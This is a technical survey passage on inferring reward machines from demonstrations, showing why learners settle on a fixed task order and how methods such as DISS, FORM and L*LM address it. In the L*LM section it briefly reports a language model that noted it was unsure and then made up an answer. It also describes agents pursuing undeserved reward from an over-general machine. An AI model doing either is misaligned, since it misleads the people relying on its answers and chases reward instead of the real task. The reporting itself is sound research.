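
With three free subgoals, the second transition identifies the whole order. For example, the transition from {a} to {a, b} occurs only in the order a, b, c. If nobody demonstrates that order, the automaton lacks the transition and rejects the order.

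Baert and colleagues' robot experiment involved nine demonstrations and six orderings. If demonstrators picked at random among six equally likely orders, nine demonstrations would include all six only 19 per cent of the time, and on average just over one order would be missing. Demonstrators with a favourite order would leave out more. Baert's (2025) dissertation, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, also presents experiments with drone surveillance and a two-jointed robot arm.

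Clustering thresholds can also make the software miss a rare order before it builds any automaton. In the video work, Baert and colleagues group similar images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats isolated points as noise. For the task of placing two blocks at separate spots, they required at least 20 points for a dense region. The arrangement with only the second block in place occurs only when someone starts with that block. If too few images show this arrangement, the software may find no cluster for it and leave out the order.

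A correct order can also go unrewarded because the software fails to recognise a completed step. In the video experiments, image-matching errors sometimes kept the reward machine from advancing after the robot had placed a block correctly, and the robot could remain stuck until the episode ended. Even so, agents trained on the learned machines performed much like agents trained on the true ones in most of the five tasks. Agents with the true machine reached a higher reward when stacking three blocks, but those with the learned machine were more accurate when placing three blocks, because two of the ten runs with the true machine failed to learn a good policy.

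Baert and colleagues report that the robot's policy converged on one path to the goal even when the automaton accepted other orders. They suggest that future agents should be able to switch paths, for example if a block becomes unavailable. A designer who needs that flexibility has to test the policy as well as the automaton.

A set of completed steps cannot represent every task. If a robot must do a, then b, then a again, the set is {a, b} both before and after the final step. Shehab and colleagues describe work by Baert and colleagues as limited to single-stage tasks, where the reward machine has a simple structure and mainly makes reward more frequent.

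*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) handles repeated steps by labelling each state of a reward machine with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the number of transitions from the start. In the task a, b, a, the two a's have depths of 0 and 2, so their states stay separate. In the errand, only the office remains after either c, m or m, c, and the depth is the same, so the two resulting states can merge. The labels come from a list of what the task requires, so this works without recordings of either route. The machine accepts m, c, o even if every demonstrator fetched coffee first, as long as the list leaves the order open.

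## Preferring the smallest automaton: chains, decompositions and first-order machines

Many learners search for the automaton with the fewest states that fits the recorded runs and their rewards, and few start with a list of what the task requires. A small machine leaves the agent less to learn and is less likely to reproduce chance patterns in the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), for example, warns that machines inferred from noisy rewards tend to become impractically large because they fit the noise.

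On the coffee-and-mail errand, however, the true, free-order automaton has one more state than the chain, and the gap grows with every item added. A search for the smallest machine therefore finds the chain first. The size difference depends on the notation, and in some notations the free-order automaton is smaller.

### From two states to five

Suppose the learner's examples are c, m, o, which earns a reward, and its beginnings (the empty trace, c, and c, m), which do not. A two-state machine that rewards any visit to the office fits these examples, but further examples raise the minimum number of states. The counts below include the finished state and use the lenient convention, under which an unlisted event changes nothing.

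| Examples added at each step | Fewest states | What the smallest machines can reward |
|---|---|---|
| c, m, o succeeds and its beginnings earn nothing | 2 | Any visit to the office |
| o earns nothing | 3 | One item, then the office |
| c, o and m, o earn nothing | 4 | Coffee, mail, office (the chain), or any two pick-ups and then the office |
| m, c, o succeeds | 4 | Any two pick-ups, then the office |
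| c, c, o and m, m, o earn nothing | 5 | The true errand |

These minimums hold because two beginnings of a run need different states if some continuation completes the task after one but not the other. In the third row, the continuation m, o completes the errand after c but not from the start, so "nothing" and "coffee" need separate states. The continuation o completes it from "coffee and mail" but from neither of those two, so "coffee and mail" is a third state, and the finished state is the fourth.

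In the third row, the chain ties with a machine that counts any two pick-ups. Both fit, but the counting machine would also reward an agent for fetching coffee twice. No four-state machine gets the errand right, because it has no state for an agent that has only mail. The first m cannot lead to the "coffee and mail" state, since m, o earns nothing. It must either keep the machine in the start state, which leaves the mail unrecorded, or lead to the "coffee" state, which treats mail as coffee.

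If a run ends at its first reward, 1,152 different four-state machines fit the third row. Of these, 864 give no reward for m, c, o. The other 288 give a reward by the end of m, c, o, but also by the end of c, c, o.

Many learners break such ties by choosing the machine with the fewest transitions between different states. The chain has three and the counting machine has five, so they choose the chain. A failed run of c, c, o would also favour the chain, because it would rule out the counting machine. Only a successful mail-first run can refute the chain; no failed run can, because every run the chain rewards is a valid errand.

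Once m, c, o has succeeded, either failure in the last row alone raises the minimum to five states. The examples don't determine every transition, but the true errand has the fewest transitions of any five-state machine that fits.

### Learners that delete repeated events

Some learners delete repeated events before the search begins, so the search never receives c, c, o. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues first remove steps without events and then reduce any run of identical events to one. On their version of the coffee-and-mail errand, this shortened the average stored trace from 78 steps to 4 and cut total automaton-learning time from about two and a half hours to 19 seconds.

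The deletion turns c, c, o into c, o, which is already recorded as a failure. The same rule applies when the agent uses the machine, so a second coffee straight after the first has no effect. But the counting machine can still give an undeserved reward if another event comes between the two pick-ups. For example, an agent could fetch mail, go to the office, fetch mail again and return to the office, which gives m, o, m, o.

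That run can replace the deleted examples. The learner needs examples in which m, o, m, o fails and c, o, m, o succeeds. A machine that does not distinguish mail from coffee treats the two runs identically, so it cannot fit both results. Deleting repeats is therefore safe for this errand if the agent explores enough, but it would make a task such as "pick up two coffees in a row" impossible to learn.

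### The price of a free order

The same test shows that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of unordered events. Suppose a task requires n events in any order and then a fixed final step. Of any two different sets of completed events, one, S, contains an event e that the other, T, lacks. If the events missing from S then occur, followed by the final step, the task is complete after S but not after T, because e has still not occurred. Each of the 2ⁿ sets therefore needs its own state.

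A chain only has to count how far the agent has got, so for n free events it needs n + 1 unfinished states. For five events, as given earlier, that is 6 states against 32 for the right machine. For ten, it is 11 against 1,024. A learner that adds states one at a time will reach the chain long before the right machine, and if all the successes follow one order, the chain fits them and no more states are needed.

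Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner does receive successful runs in other orders, because the agent explores and gets the true reward. Like the joint-inference algorithm described earlier, the learner stores each run that contradicts its current machine, then searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs. In the office experiments, the agent practised on 50 randomly generated grids. Breaking a decoration ended the run in failure, so the smallest correct machine for the errand had six states, one more than in the table. The learner built its final machines from 29 stored runs on average, about four of them successes.

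A comparison in another environment, WaterWorld, shows the effect of leaving part of the order free more directly. The agent moves around a box and touches drifting coloured balls. One task was to touch red, green and blue in that order. Another required red before green but allowed blue at any time, which makes three of the six orders valid.

| WaterWorld task | States | Stored runs | Successes among them | Time spent learning automata |
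|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 4 | 26.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 seconds |
| Red before green, blue at any time | 6 | 48.4 | 15.4 | 129.5 seconds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | 5 | 61.4 | 11.7 | 111.8 seconds |

Freeing one event made the search 35 times slower, a bigger slowdown than adding a fourth event to the chain caused. In CraftWorld, the average time rose from about a minute for a six-state task to 36 minutes for a seven-state one. The 36-minute average excludes five of the 20 runs, in which a single search exceeded the two-hour limit. A designer who sets a tight time limit may therefore be left with an earlier, smaller machine, even though the agent has already recorded the run that contradicts it.

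Varied training grids also matter, because a floor plan can prevent the failure that would have forced the learner to add a state. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues estimate that a designer building grids by hand needs at most one grid per route to the reward, provided nothing in the task causes irreversible failure.

A learner can also choose its machine by a standard other than size. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner looks for the machine that best predicts the next event, within a limit on the number of states. This avoids the two-state machine, which cannot predict that mail follows coffee. But if every recording has coffee first, the chain predicts every event perfectly, so choosing by prediction doesn't add the missing order either.

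### Splitting the errand among small machines

The 2ⁿ states are necessary only if a single machine describes the whole task. The task can instead be split among several small machines, as in *RM-VLM*, with reward given when all of them accept. Three two-state machines are enough for the errand: one accepts once coffee has occurred, one accepts once mail has occurred, and one accepts whenever the latest event is the office. Together they reward c, m, o and m, c, o, but not c, c, o or o, c, m. For n free events, n + 1 such machines have 2n + 2 states in total, which is 12 for five events.

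Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) showed how to infer conjunctions of this kind in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*. The designer chooses the number of machines, and a logic solver looks for a set of that size in which every machine accepts every successful example and each failure is rejected by at least one machine.

"Smallest" is ambiguous when there are several machines. A pair of machines with three states each is neither larger nor smaller than a pair with two and four. The software therefore returns every combination of sizes that fits, unless another fitting combination makes at least one machine smaller and none larger.

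In one example, an agent had two independent ordering tasks, each requiring one colour before another. A machine for each task needs three states: waiting for the first colour, waiting for the second, and done. A single machine for both tasks has nine. Lauffer and colleagues' software recovered the two small machines from examples of success and failure.

They also tested how far the method scales within a ten-minute limit. With ten examples, it could infer up to 11 machines when the tasks used two symbols and up to eight when they used four. With two machines and four symbols, it handled 190 examples. The ordinary search for a single machine scaled better, as they expected, because finding a decomposition is harder. The examples were random, so these tests don't show what happens when the data contain only one order.

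To compare descriptions, Lauffer and colleagues use a formula that measures their length. For a machine with m states, F accepting states, k possible events and z transitions that change the state, the length is

3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln k + (F + 1) ln m + z(ln k + 2 ln m).

A conjunction gets a discount for information that its machines share. Applying the formula to unordered tasks gives these lengths:

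| Description | Two free events | Five free events |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22 | 48 |
| One machine that accepts every order | 33 | 732 |
| Conjunction of two-state machines | 27 | 61 |

For five events, the description of the free order is 15 times as long as that of the chain in a single machine, but only about a quarter longer in a conjunction. Decomposition therefore removes most, but not all, of the bias towards a fixed order. If every recording follows the same order, a learner that only minimises description length will still choose the chain.

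A designer can go further by limiting every machine to two states. Any conjunction that accepts c, m, o; c, m, c, o; and c, m, m, o must then also accept m, c, o, even if nobody has recorded a mail-first run. In each machine, o leads to acceptance from the state reached after c, m. If another c or m moves the machine to its other state, o must lead to acceptance from there too, so the machine accepts every run that ends at the office. If neither event moves it, the machine stays in that state once it arrives, and it arrives by the second pick-up whether c or m comes first.

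The limit has the opposite effect if the staff do want the coffee first. No conjunction of two-state machines can accept those three runs and reject m, c, o, so the learner will reward mail-first errands until one of them fails. The search will then find no solution, and the designer will know to allow a three-state machine.

Lauffer and colleagues also tried decompositions with Demonstration Informed Specification Search, which learns from demonstrations by guessing labelled examples that would explain them. The agent had to reach a target while avoiding a hazard, and if it touched a certain kind of tile, it had to touch another kind before finishing. An earlier version had learned a single automaton that was too permissive, allowing a visit that the task prohibited. The decomposition captured the task exactly, in a comparable time and with fewer than 60 labelled examples. This is only one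 task, but it suggests that decomposition can help when a single automaton is too permissive, as well as when it is too strict.

### One transition for "all of them"

*FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) introduced first-order reward machines, a notation in which the free order is shorter to write than the chain. An ordinary reward machine labels its transitions with individual events, such as "checkpoint 0". A first-order machine can also use conditions on groups of objects, such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "some blue checkpoint".

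To check an "all" condition, the software keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. The transition occurs once every object in the group is on the list, regardless of order or repetition. The software then clears the list.

If coffee and mail both carry the label "item", the errand becomes "all items, then the office". That takes three states however many items there are, while a chain takes four for two items and seven for five. On the examples that led to the tie between the chain and the counting machine, "some item, then the office" fails because c, o earned no reward, but "all items, then the office" fits. The learner will choose this machine because it is smaller than the chain, and the machine will accept m, c, o even though the learner never saw that ordering.

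The agent still needs to know which objects remain, so the software adds one yes-or-no value per object to its observations. With six objects, there are still 64 possible sets of completed events. These sets no longer make the machine harder to infer, but the agent may need a lot of practice to find good routes through them.

Ardon and colleagues compared their method with Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner on a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints. Both methods used the same kind of logic-based search and tried to minimise the machine's size. Each search had a one-hour limit. The times below are for the last search, which found the correct machine.

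| Task | First-order machine | Ordinary reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 3 states, 1.0 second | 5 states, 16.3 seconds |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 4 states, 0.5 seconds | 4 states, 0.6 seconds |
| Any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | 5 states, 12.8 seconds | 7 states needed, search timed out |

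Only the last task could not be learned with ordinary reward machines. The correct ordinary machine for it had only two more states than the first-order version but twice as many transitions. The green task had no free ordering for the first-order notation to compress, so the notation gave almost no advantage there.

In the transfer experiments, Ardon and colleagues reused the first-order machine for two yellow checkpoints on grids with four and six, and it kept its three states. By the 2ⁿ count, an ordinary machine would need 17 states for four checkpoints and 65 for six. It would also have to accept 24 orders for four checkpoints and 720 for six.

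The agent had a separate policy for each state of the machine, so Ardon and colleagues could retrain the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints and keep the one for reaching the goal. On both new grids, this was much faster than learning from scratch. Retraining both old policies gave a decent improvement with four checkpoints but only a marginal one with six. An agent with a single policy for the whole machine failed on both. A compact machine isn't enough for fast transfer, which also depends on whether the agent learns separate policies for the machine's states.

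### When "all of them" is too broad

In these experiments, the task was to visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order. If it had required checkpoint 0 before checkpoint 1, the same successful runs would have led the learner to the same rule, which would have rewarded the wrong order. If one of six objects must come before another, the "all" rule accepts 720 orders, 360 of them wrong. Similarly, "all dishes, then finish" would reward a robot for placing a bowl before the plates that belong under it. The learner can correct this only if it records a failed run in the wrong order.

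An "all" condition also depends on a complete list of objects. Ardon and colleagues' software compiles this list from its recorded traces. This works on the training grid because a successful run there must visit every yellow checkpoint. On a new grid, the machine would not require a visit to a yellow checkpoint missing from the list, so it could give the reward too early. A designer who transfers the machine should therefore supply the new grid's list rather than wait for the agent to discover the objects.

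The choice of group can cause the opposite error. If the training office contains only coffee and mail, the recordings fit both "coffee and mail" and "all items". In an office that also has a newspaper, a machine that uses "all items" would withhold the reward until the agent fetched the newspaper too. Testing the machine in an office with an extra, irrelevant item would reveal this error.

Some partial orders don't fit the notation. The software clears its list at every transition, so a yellow checkpoint visited before the required blue one does not count towards "all yellow". That is correct for the task in the experiment, but not for one in which the agent may visit the yellow checkpoints at any time. The same problem arises in the WaterWorld task where red must come before green, but blue can come before, between or after them. A first-order machine would need ordinary states to track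 those possibilities, and a search for the smallest machine would again find the chain first.

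## Counting an order as evidence only when it was costly: Demonstration Informed Specification Search

A search for the smallest automaton treats all coffee-first runs alike, whether the demonstrator passed the coffee machine on the way to the mail or walked away from the mail to reach it. Software with a map of the building can distinguish these cases and give little weight to the convenient runs. If getting coffee first took extra walking, the demonstrator must have had a reason, and a rule about the order is one possibility.

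Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and several co-authors developed this idea in papers from 2017 to 2024. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a method, DISS, that can learn an automaton from one or two demonstrations.

### What ten coffee-first runs are worth

Take the nine-square corridor again, with coffee on square 0, mail on square 6 and the office through a door at square 3. Suppose a demonstrator who may use either order picks a route with probability proportional to exp(−length), so each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. For simplicity, consider only the shortest route for each order.

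If coffee-first is d steps shorter than mail-first, this free demonstrator chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A demonstrator who has to get coffee first chooses it every time. Each coffee-first run therefore multiplies the odds of a coffee-first rule by 1 + e^(−d).

| Starting square | Steps, coffee-first | Steps, mail-first | Free demonstrator gets coffee first | Odds for the rule after one run | After ten runs |
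|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 88% | 1.1 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 50% | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 12% | 8.4 to 1 | 1.7 billion to 1 |

A likelihood that doubles for every satisfied clause gives 1,024 to 1 after ten runs from any of these squares. That ratio is right only for square 3, and it overstates the evidence from square 2 by a factor of almost 300.

One run from square 4 gives about as much evidence about the order as 17 runs from square 2. A designer who can't move the goals the way Sobti and colleagues do can therefore get much of the same benefit by starting demonstrators where the suspected order is inconvenient.

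The figures depend on how strongly people prefer short routes. If the preference were a tenth as strong, a free demonstrator on square 2 would get coffee first only 55 per cent of the time, and ten coffee-first runs would favour the rule by about 400 to 1. Software that assumes the demonstrator cares little about short routes will therefore count the same runs as stronger evidence for the rule.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

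The published methods use the principle of maximum entropy rather than assuming exp(−length). They assume that the demonstrator completes the task at some given rate and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible.

In the 2017 version, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts entirely at random. If every demonstration satisfies a candidate rule, each one multiplies the rule's likelihood by 1/p, where p is the chance that random actions would satisfy it. Given unlimited time, an agent wandering at random from square 2 reaches the coffee before the mail two times in three, so ten coffee-first runs would favour a coffee-first rule by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. From square 4 the chance is one in three, so ten such runs would favour the rule by about 59,000 to 1.

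This likelihood follows the size principle, because a stricter rule has a smaller p. When every demonstration is coffee-first, the chain therefore always has a higher likelihood than the free-order errand, and the layout affects only how much higher.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the same fact to save time by letting the search skip a candidate rule if a stricter one accepts the same demonstrations. They tested this on a robot whose rules for avoiding lava and reaching a recharging tile were already known. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the software correctly inferred that a wet robot must cross a drying tile before recharging. It took about 95 seconds and calculated p for only 172 of the candidates.

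The comparison works poorly when chance affects the outcome, because it lets the predicted behaviour depend on luck the agent has not had yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this by calculating backwards from the final step. A finished run is worth λ if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. At earlier points,

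Q(action) = average of V over what might happen next,

V = ln(sum of exp(Q) over the available actions),

and the agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V). The setting λ is the rationality coefficient. At λ = 10, an agent whose last move decides the outcome is about 22,000 times as likely to choose success as failure.

These equations don't penalize extra steps, but they still favor short routes. An agent that finishes early can use its remaining moves in any way, so more of its possible runs succeed. With four moves to choose from at each step, a route that finishes two steps sooner has 4², or 16, times as many successful continuations, if nothing can undo the success. The exp(−length) rule gives a ratio of 7.4, so it is a simplification but not an extreme one.

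In one test, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia gave the software six demonstrations of the lava task. One had failed because the agent kept slipping, but it was not labeled as a failure. The full task still had the highest likelihood, about 160,000 times that of the runner-up, which left out the lava rule. In another test, the only demonstration was a failure. The causal version made the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives, while the older version ranked it last, below acting at random.

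These tests compared a handful of candidates the researchers had chosen. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to find good candidates and said good priors are essential to avoid overfitting, especially with only one or two demonstrations.

### How the search proposes an automaton

DISS finds candidate task specifications by guessing whether routes the demonstrator did not take would satisfy the task. In the example, an agent moves through an 8-by-8 grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles, and wind has a 1/32 chance of pushing it down at each move. The agent slips into the water, then detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile. The search repeats four steps.

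1. The software draws a small automaton that fits its labelled traces. At first it has none, so it might draw "avoid lava and reach a recharging tile".
2. A planner works out how an agent with that task would behave over 15 steps. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln of its probability under this behaviour. Here the trip to the drying tile is surprising, because the agent could have gone straight to recharge.
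3. The software looks for a pivot, which is a point where another route could branch off from the demonstrated one. If making the alternatives less valuable would make the demonstration more probable, it picks an alternative that the candidate accepts and labels it rejected. If making them more valuable would help, it picks a rejected alternative and labels it accepted. In the example, it labels the direct route from water to recharging as rejected.
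4. The software draws a new automaton that fits the enlarged set of labels. One of the simplest requires a wet agent to dry off before recharging.

The labels are only guesses, so the software must be able to abandon them. It scores each automaton by

energy = description length + θ × surprise,

where lower is better and θ sets the weight of the surprise. It always moves to a candidate with lower energy and sometimes to one with higher energy, though less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the best candidates so far.

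In the errand example, suppose the current candidate allows either order and the demonstrator on square 4 goes for the coffee first. The surprising move is the first step away from the mail. The software would label m, c, o as rejected, and the chain is one of the automata that fit.

From square 2, the same search would probably still end with the chain. Each coffee-first run lowers the chain's surprise by only 0.13 relative to the free-order errand, but the chain's description is also shorter by 11 under the length formula that Lauffer and colleagues used. With θ = 1, that difference favours the chain by more than 50,000 to 1 before any demonstrations. Accounting for a route's convenience keeps convenient runs from adding much to this advantage, but does not remove it.

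A mail-first demonstration would count against the chain without ruling it out, because the method allows for failed runs. At λ = 10, one would roughly cancel the chain's advantage in length, and two would reverse it. Splitting the task into small machines would also help, since it shrinks the gap in length from 11 to about 5.

### Two tests on the lava grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on this grid in two ways. In the incremental test, they gave it one incomplete demonstration and the rules about lava and recharging. In the full test, they gave it two complete demonstrations and no rules. They compared DISS with a version that chose pivots at random and with a search that tried automata in order of size.

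| Test | DISS | Random pivots | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 353 seconds | 464 seconds | 820 seconds |
| Full | 542 seconds | 764 seconds | 617 seconds |

DISS also found better-scoring automata than either alternative, and more of them. In the incremental test, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the full test, its score improved sharply at round 15, when it learned that touching lava makes success impossible. In both tests, it learned that the agent must dry off after touching water before it recharges.

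The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly in what they accepted after the agent had reached a recharging tile. Many alternatives scored exactly the same, because in this layout the agent could do little after recharging before the 15 steps ran out. The results cover one task on one grid, and that task's only ordering rule was real, so they do not show how often DISS would learn an ordering rule that the task does not have.

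### Habits, bad maps and tied explanations

A demonstrator may take a longer route for reasons other than a rule. Suppose someone on square 4 always gets coffee first out of habit. Ten such runs favour the nonexistent rule by 1.7 billion to 1, far more than the 1,024 to 1 from the doubling likelihood. The calculation assumes ten separate decisions to take the longer walk, but the demonstrator may have made one decision years ago. One run from each of ten people would be better evidence, unless they share an office convention.

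Errors in the map can do as much damage. Suppose the map omits a shortcut, so coffee-first looks two steps longer when it is two steps shorter. The software will then compute 1.7 billion to 1 for evidence worth 3.6 to 1. The same happens if the map is right but leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, such as a crowded corridor or mail that arrives late in the morning.

In other cases, the demonstrations don't favour one explanation over another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that only prior knowledge or other information can separate two tasks that lead to very similar behaviour in a given environment. In the four-square house, where coffee always comes first, each run leaves the odds unchanged, so the choice depends on description length. The runs therefore don't add to an environmental bias, but a preference for short descriptions can still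 produce one.

DISS can also make mistakes when two actions have the same effect, such as walking into either of two walls. It may treat one as a rejected alternative to the other, and so label the demonstration itself a failure. The proposed remedy is to treat all actions as equivalent at first and separate them only when some candidate task gives them different values.

### Asking a language model about an undemonstrated order

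A written description of the task can resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) combine DISS with a large language model that is given the description. When they asked the model for a complete automaton, the automaton's structure seemed random and bore little relation to the task. They therefore ask it only whether particular traces satisfy the description, and they restrict its answers to yes, no or unsure.

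The software finds two small automata that fit all the labels so far, then asks the model about a trace on which they disagree. A yes or no becomes a new label and rules out one of the two. If the answer is "unsure", the software ignores it and asks about something else. This process runs inside every round of DISS, starting from the labels DISS has guessed.

The software could ask about m, c, o in the errand even if nobody had ever fetched the mail first, or if the floor plan made that impossible. Given the description "bring the coffee and the mail to the office", a competent model should answer yes, and that one answer rules out the chain. If the description does not settle the order, the model should answer "unsure", and the software then relies on the demonstrations.

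Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on the lava grid with two demonstrations and up to 32 questions per round, using Mixtral-8x7B, a much weaker model than those available now. With no questions, the search never matched the true automaton's score within the allowed rounds. More questions generally led to better scores, and many runs found exactly the right automaton.

The demonstrations remained useful even when the description included every rule, since the software still needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good automaton. When the researchers removed the drying rule from the description, the search could usually recover it from the demonstrations. Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer.

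The software stores a wrong answer as a label like any other, never repeats the question within that search, and considers only automata that agree with the label. Demonstrations can expose a wrong approval but may not expose a wrong rejection. If the model wrongly approves c, o, the demonstrator's trip to fetch the mail becomes surprising, which can lead DISS to label c, o as rejected. If the model wrongly rejects m, c, o and every demonstration gets coffee first, the resulting chain makes those demonstrations less surprising, so the score improves and the data contain no evidence of the error.

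The software also checks its stored labels before querying the model. If DISS has already tentatively labeled m, c, o as failing, it doesn't query the model about that order in that round, even if the description plainly allows either order. A designer can avoid this by asking about the alternative orders and fixing the answers before DISS starts assigning tentative labels.

One published transcript shows how a wrong label could arise. The model approved a trace of recharging followed by drying after checking only that it included a recharging tile. The answer was right, but a trace of water followed directly by recharging would also pass this check, even though it breaks the drying rule.

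### Wrong answers that repetition cannot fix

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if the model is usually right about that question. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times per number whether binary numbers were divisible by three. For several numbers, fewer than half the answers were right, so asking more times would only make a wrong majority more likely.

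Their learner, CAPAL, uses no demonstrations. It decides whether two beginnings of a trace lead to the same state by comparing the model's answers over many continuations. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the answers for two beginnings that lead to the same state will still differ on about 18 per cent of continuations, so CAPAL assigns two beginnings to different states only when their answers differ clearly more often than that. This could hide a small but important difference, such as the one between "coffee only" and "mail only", which differ only on continuations that supply exactly one of the two items before the office.

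CAPAL relies on counterexamples to correct such mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that it reaches the right automaton if a perfect checker compares each hypothesis with the true task and returns a trace on which they differ. A designer with such a checker for the errand would already have a correct specification in some form.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) replaces the perfect checker with trial runs in Minecraft. GPT-5.5 judges traces against an instruction, and the agent then tries to follow the learned automaton. The results were good for standing rules. When the task was to collect diamonds but sleep at night, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the rule in all five trials. Two agents that wrote their own code never did both in the same trial, even with added checks. People had supplied eight counterexamples to help CEDAR learn the sleeping rule.

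Trial runs are less useful for finding an extra order, because learning stops once the agent succeeds, and an agent that follows the coffee-first chain completes the errand.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) put the questions to a person instead. Their software keeps every formula up to a set size that fits the labels, and asks about traces on which its best guess and a rival disagree. In tests with an error-free simulated teacher, it identified all 36 formulas when it compared its best guess with every rival. After the initial labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions if it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 if it was limited to sequences possible in a given environment.

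The saving comes partly from leaving some questions unanswered. In a taxi simulation, the software could not distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver", because delivery always requires a pick-up. A designer who wants an automaton that works in other buildings should let the software ask about impossible sequences too, since a person can judge the order m, c, o even if they can't perform it.

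Random tests are a poor substitute for these targeted questions. The software often stopped at a wrong formula in a faster mode that compared only three rivals at a time. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 such errors.

Teachers can also give hints in words about what a task requires. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Incorrect hints lowered the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent when the software used them to exclude formulas, but did no harm when it used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. A colleague's remark that "the coffee comes first" should therefore affect which question the software asks next, but not rule out the free-order errand.

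The errand's formula would also be large for this method. The chain can be written F(c ∧ F(m ∧ F o)), which has eight symbols by Roy and Huang's count. The free order can be written F(c ∧ F o) ∧ F(m ∧ F o), which has eleven. The largest formula they tested had seven symbols, and extending one search to nine produced 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. If a designer stopped at eight or nine symbols, the candidates could include the chain but not the true errand. The teacher could still eliminate the chain by approving m, c, o.

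## A learner that gathers its own traces: Prob-IRM

An agent that practises the errand can learn without a teacher that the mail may come first, but only if it tries that order and something other than the learned machine confirms the result. Training on a coffee-first machine makes the agent less likely to try that order. If its event detectors are also unreliable, the software may discard a mail-first run as noise. Both problems apply to Prob-IRM, a method for learning reward machines from unreliable detectors.

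### Train, check and relearn

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic loop. The agent explores at random until it completes the task for the first time. The software then builds the smallest machine that fits the stored traces, and the agent trains on it. After every step, the software compares the machine's state with the environment's own report on the task. It looks for three kinds of contradiction:

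- The environment reports success, but the machine is not in its accepting state.
- The environment reports failure, but the machine is not in its rejecting state.
- The machine has accepted or rejected the run, but the task is still under way.

Any of these ends the episode. The software adds the trace to the store and searches again. A plain Q-learning agent then resets all its value estimates and restarts training.

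Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the revisions must eventually stop, using much the same argument as for the joint-inference algorithm. The proof does not bound how long the next contradiction may take to appear.

The loop can correct a machine only if the environment reports true task completion. The agent's training reward comes from the machine, so if a designer removes that report and uses the chain to determine when the errand is complete, no run can show that the chain is wrong. Parac and colleagues assume that the report is always right, even when the event detectors are not, and suggest that a human supervisor could supply it.

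### The trained agent exposes one error and hides the other

The nine-square corridor has coffee on square 0, mail on square 6 and the office door at square 3. If the trained agent still takes a random action a tenth of the time, as in the experiments of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, it makes any particular unplanned move 2.5 per cent of the time, because it has four moves to choose from.

| Machine the agent trained on | Run that contradicts it | Frequency from square 1 | Frequency from square 8 |
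|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-first chain, early mail ignored | m, c, o succeeds | About 1 run in 3 billion | About 1 run in 40 |
| Any visit to the office earns reward | The agent reaches the office with the errand unfinished | Almost every run | Almost every run |

An agent trained on the over-generalised machine walks straight to the office, which exposes the error. Training makes this error easier to find because the agent seeks out the undeserved reward whenever it is quicker to reach than the real one.

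Training on the chain has the opposite effect. From square 1, the agent would have to make five unplanned moves to reach the mail before the coffee, then one more to enter the office before it went back for the mail. From square 8, it passes the mail on its way to the coffee, so it needs only one unplanned move, through the office door. Without that move, it produces m, c, m, o, which the chain and the environment both accept, so the 18-step detour never shows up as an error.

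Many learners give the agent a small extra reward whenever the machine moves closer to its accepting state. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* that this helps expose incorrect machines, because it encourages the agent to act on them and so produce traces that contradict them. This works for the machine that rewards any office visit. But on the chain, their formula gives the agent 0.98 for fetching coffee first and −0.01 for fetching mail first, which pushes it further from the run that would expose the error.

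Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner still found the true machine for coffee and mail. It trained on 50 random grids, and in many of them the mail was presumably closer than the coffee, as it is from square 8. Resetting the value estimates after each revision also makes the agent explore almost at random again for a while. A designer with a single map could get some of the same variety by changing the starting square.

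### Why one contradiction is no longer enough

If the detectors are reliable, a single successful trace m, c, o permanently rules out the chain, because every later machine must fit that trace. But an unreliable detector could produce the same trace by missing the coffee when the agent fetched it first.

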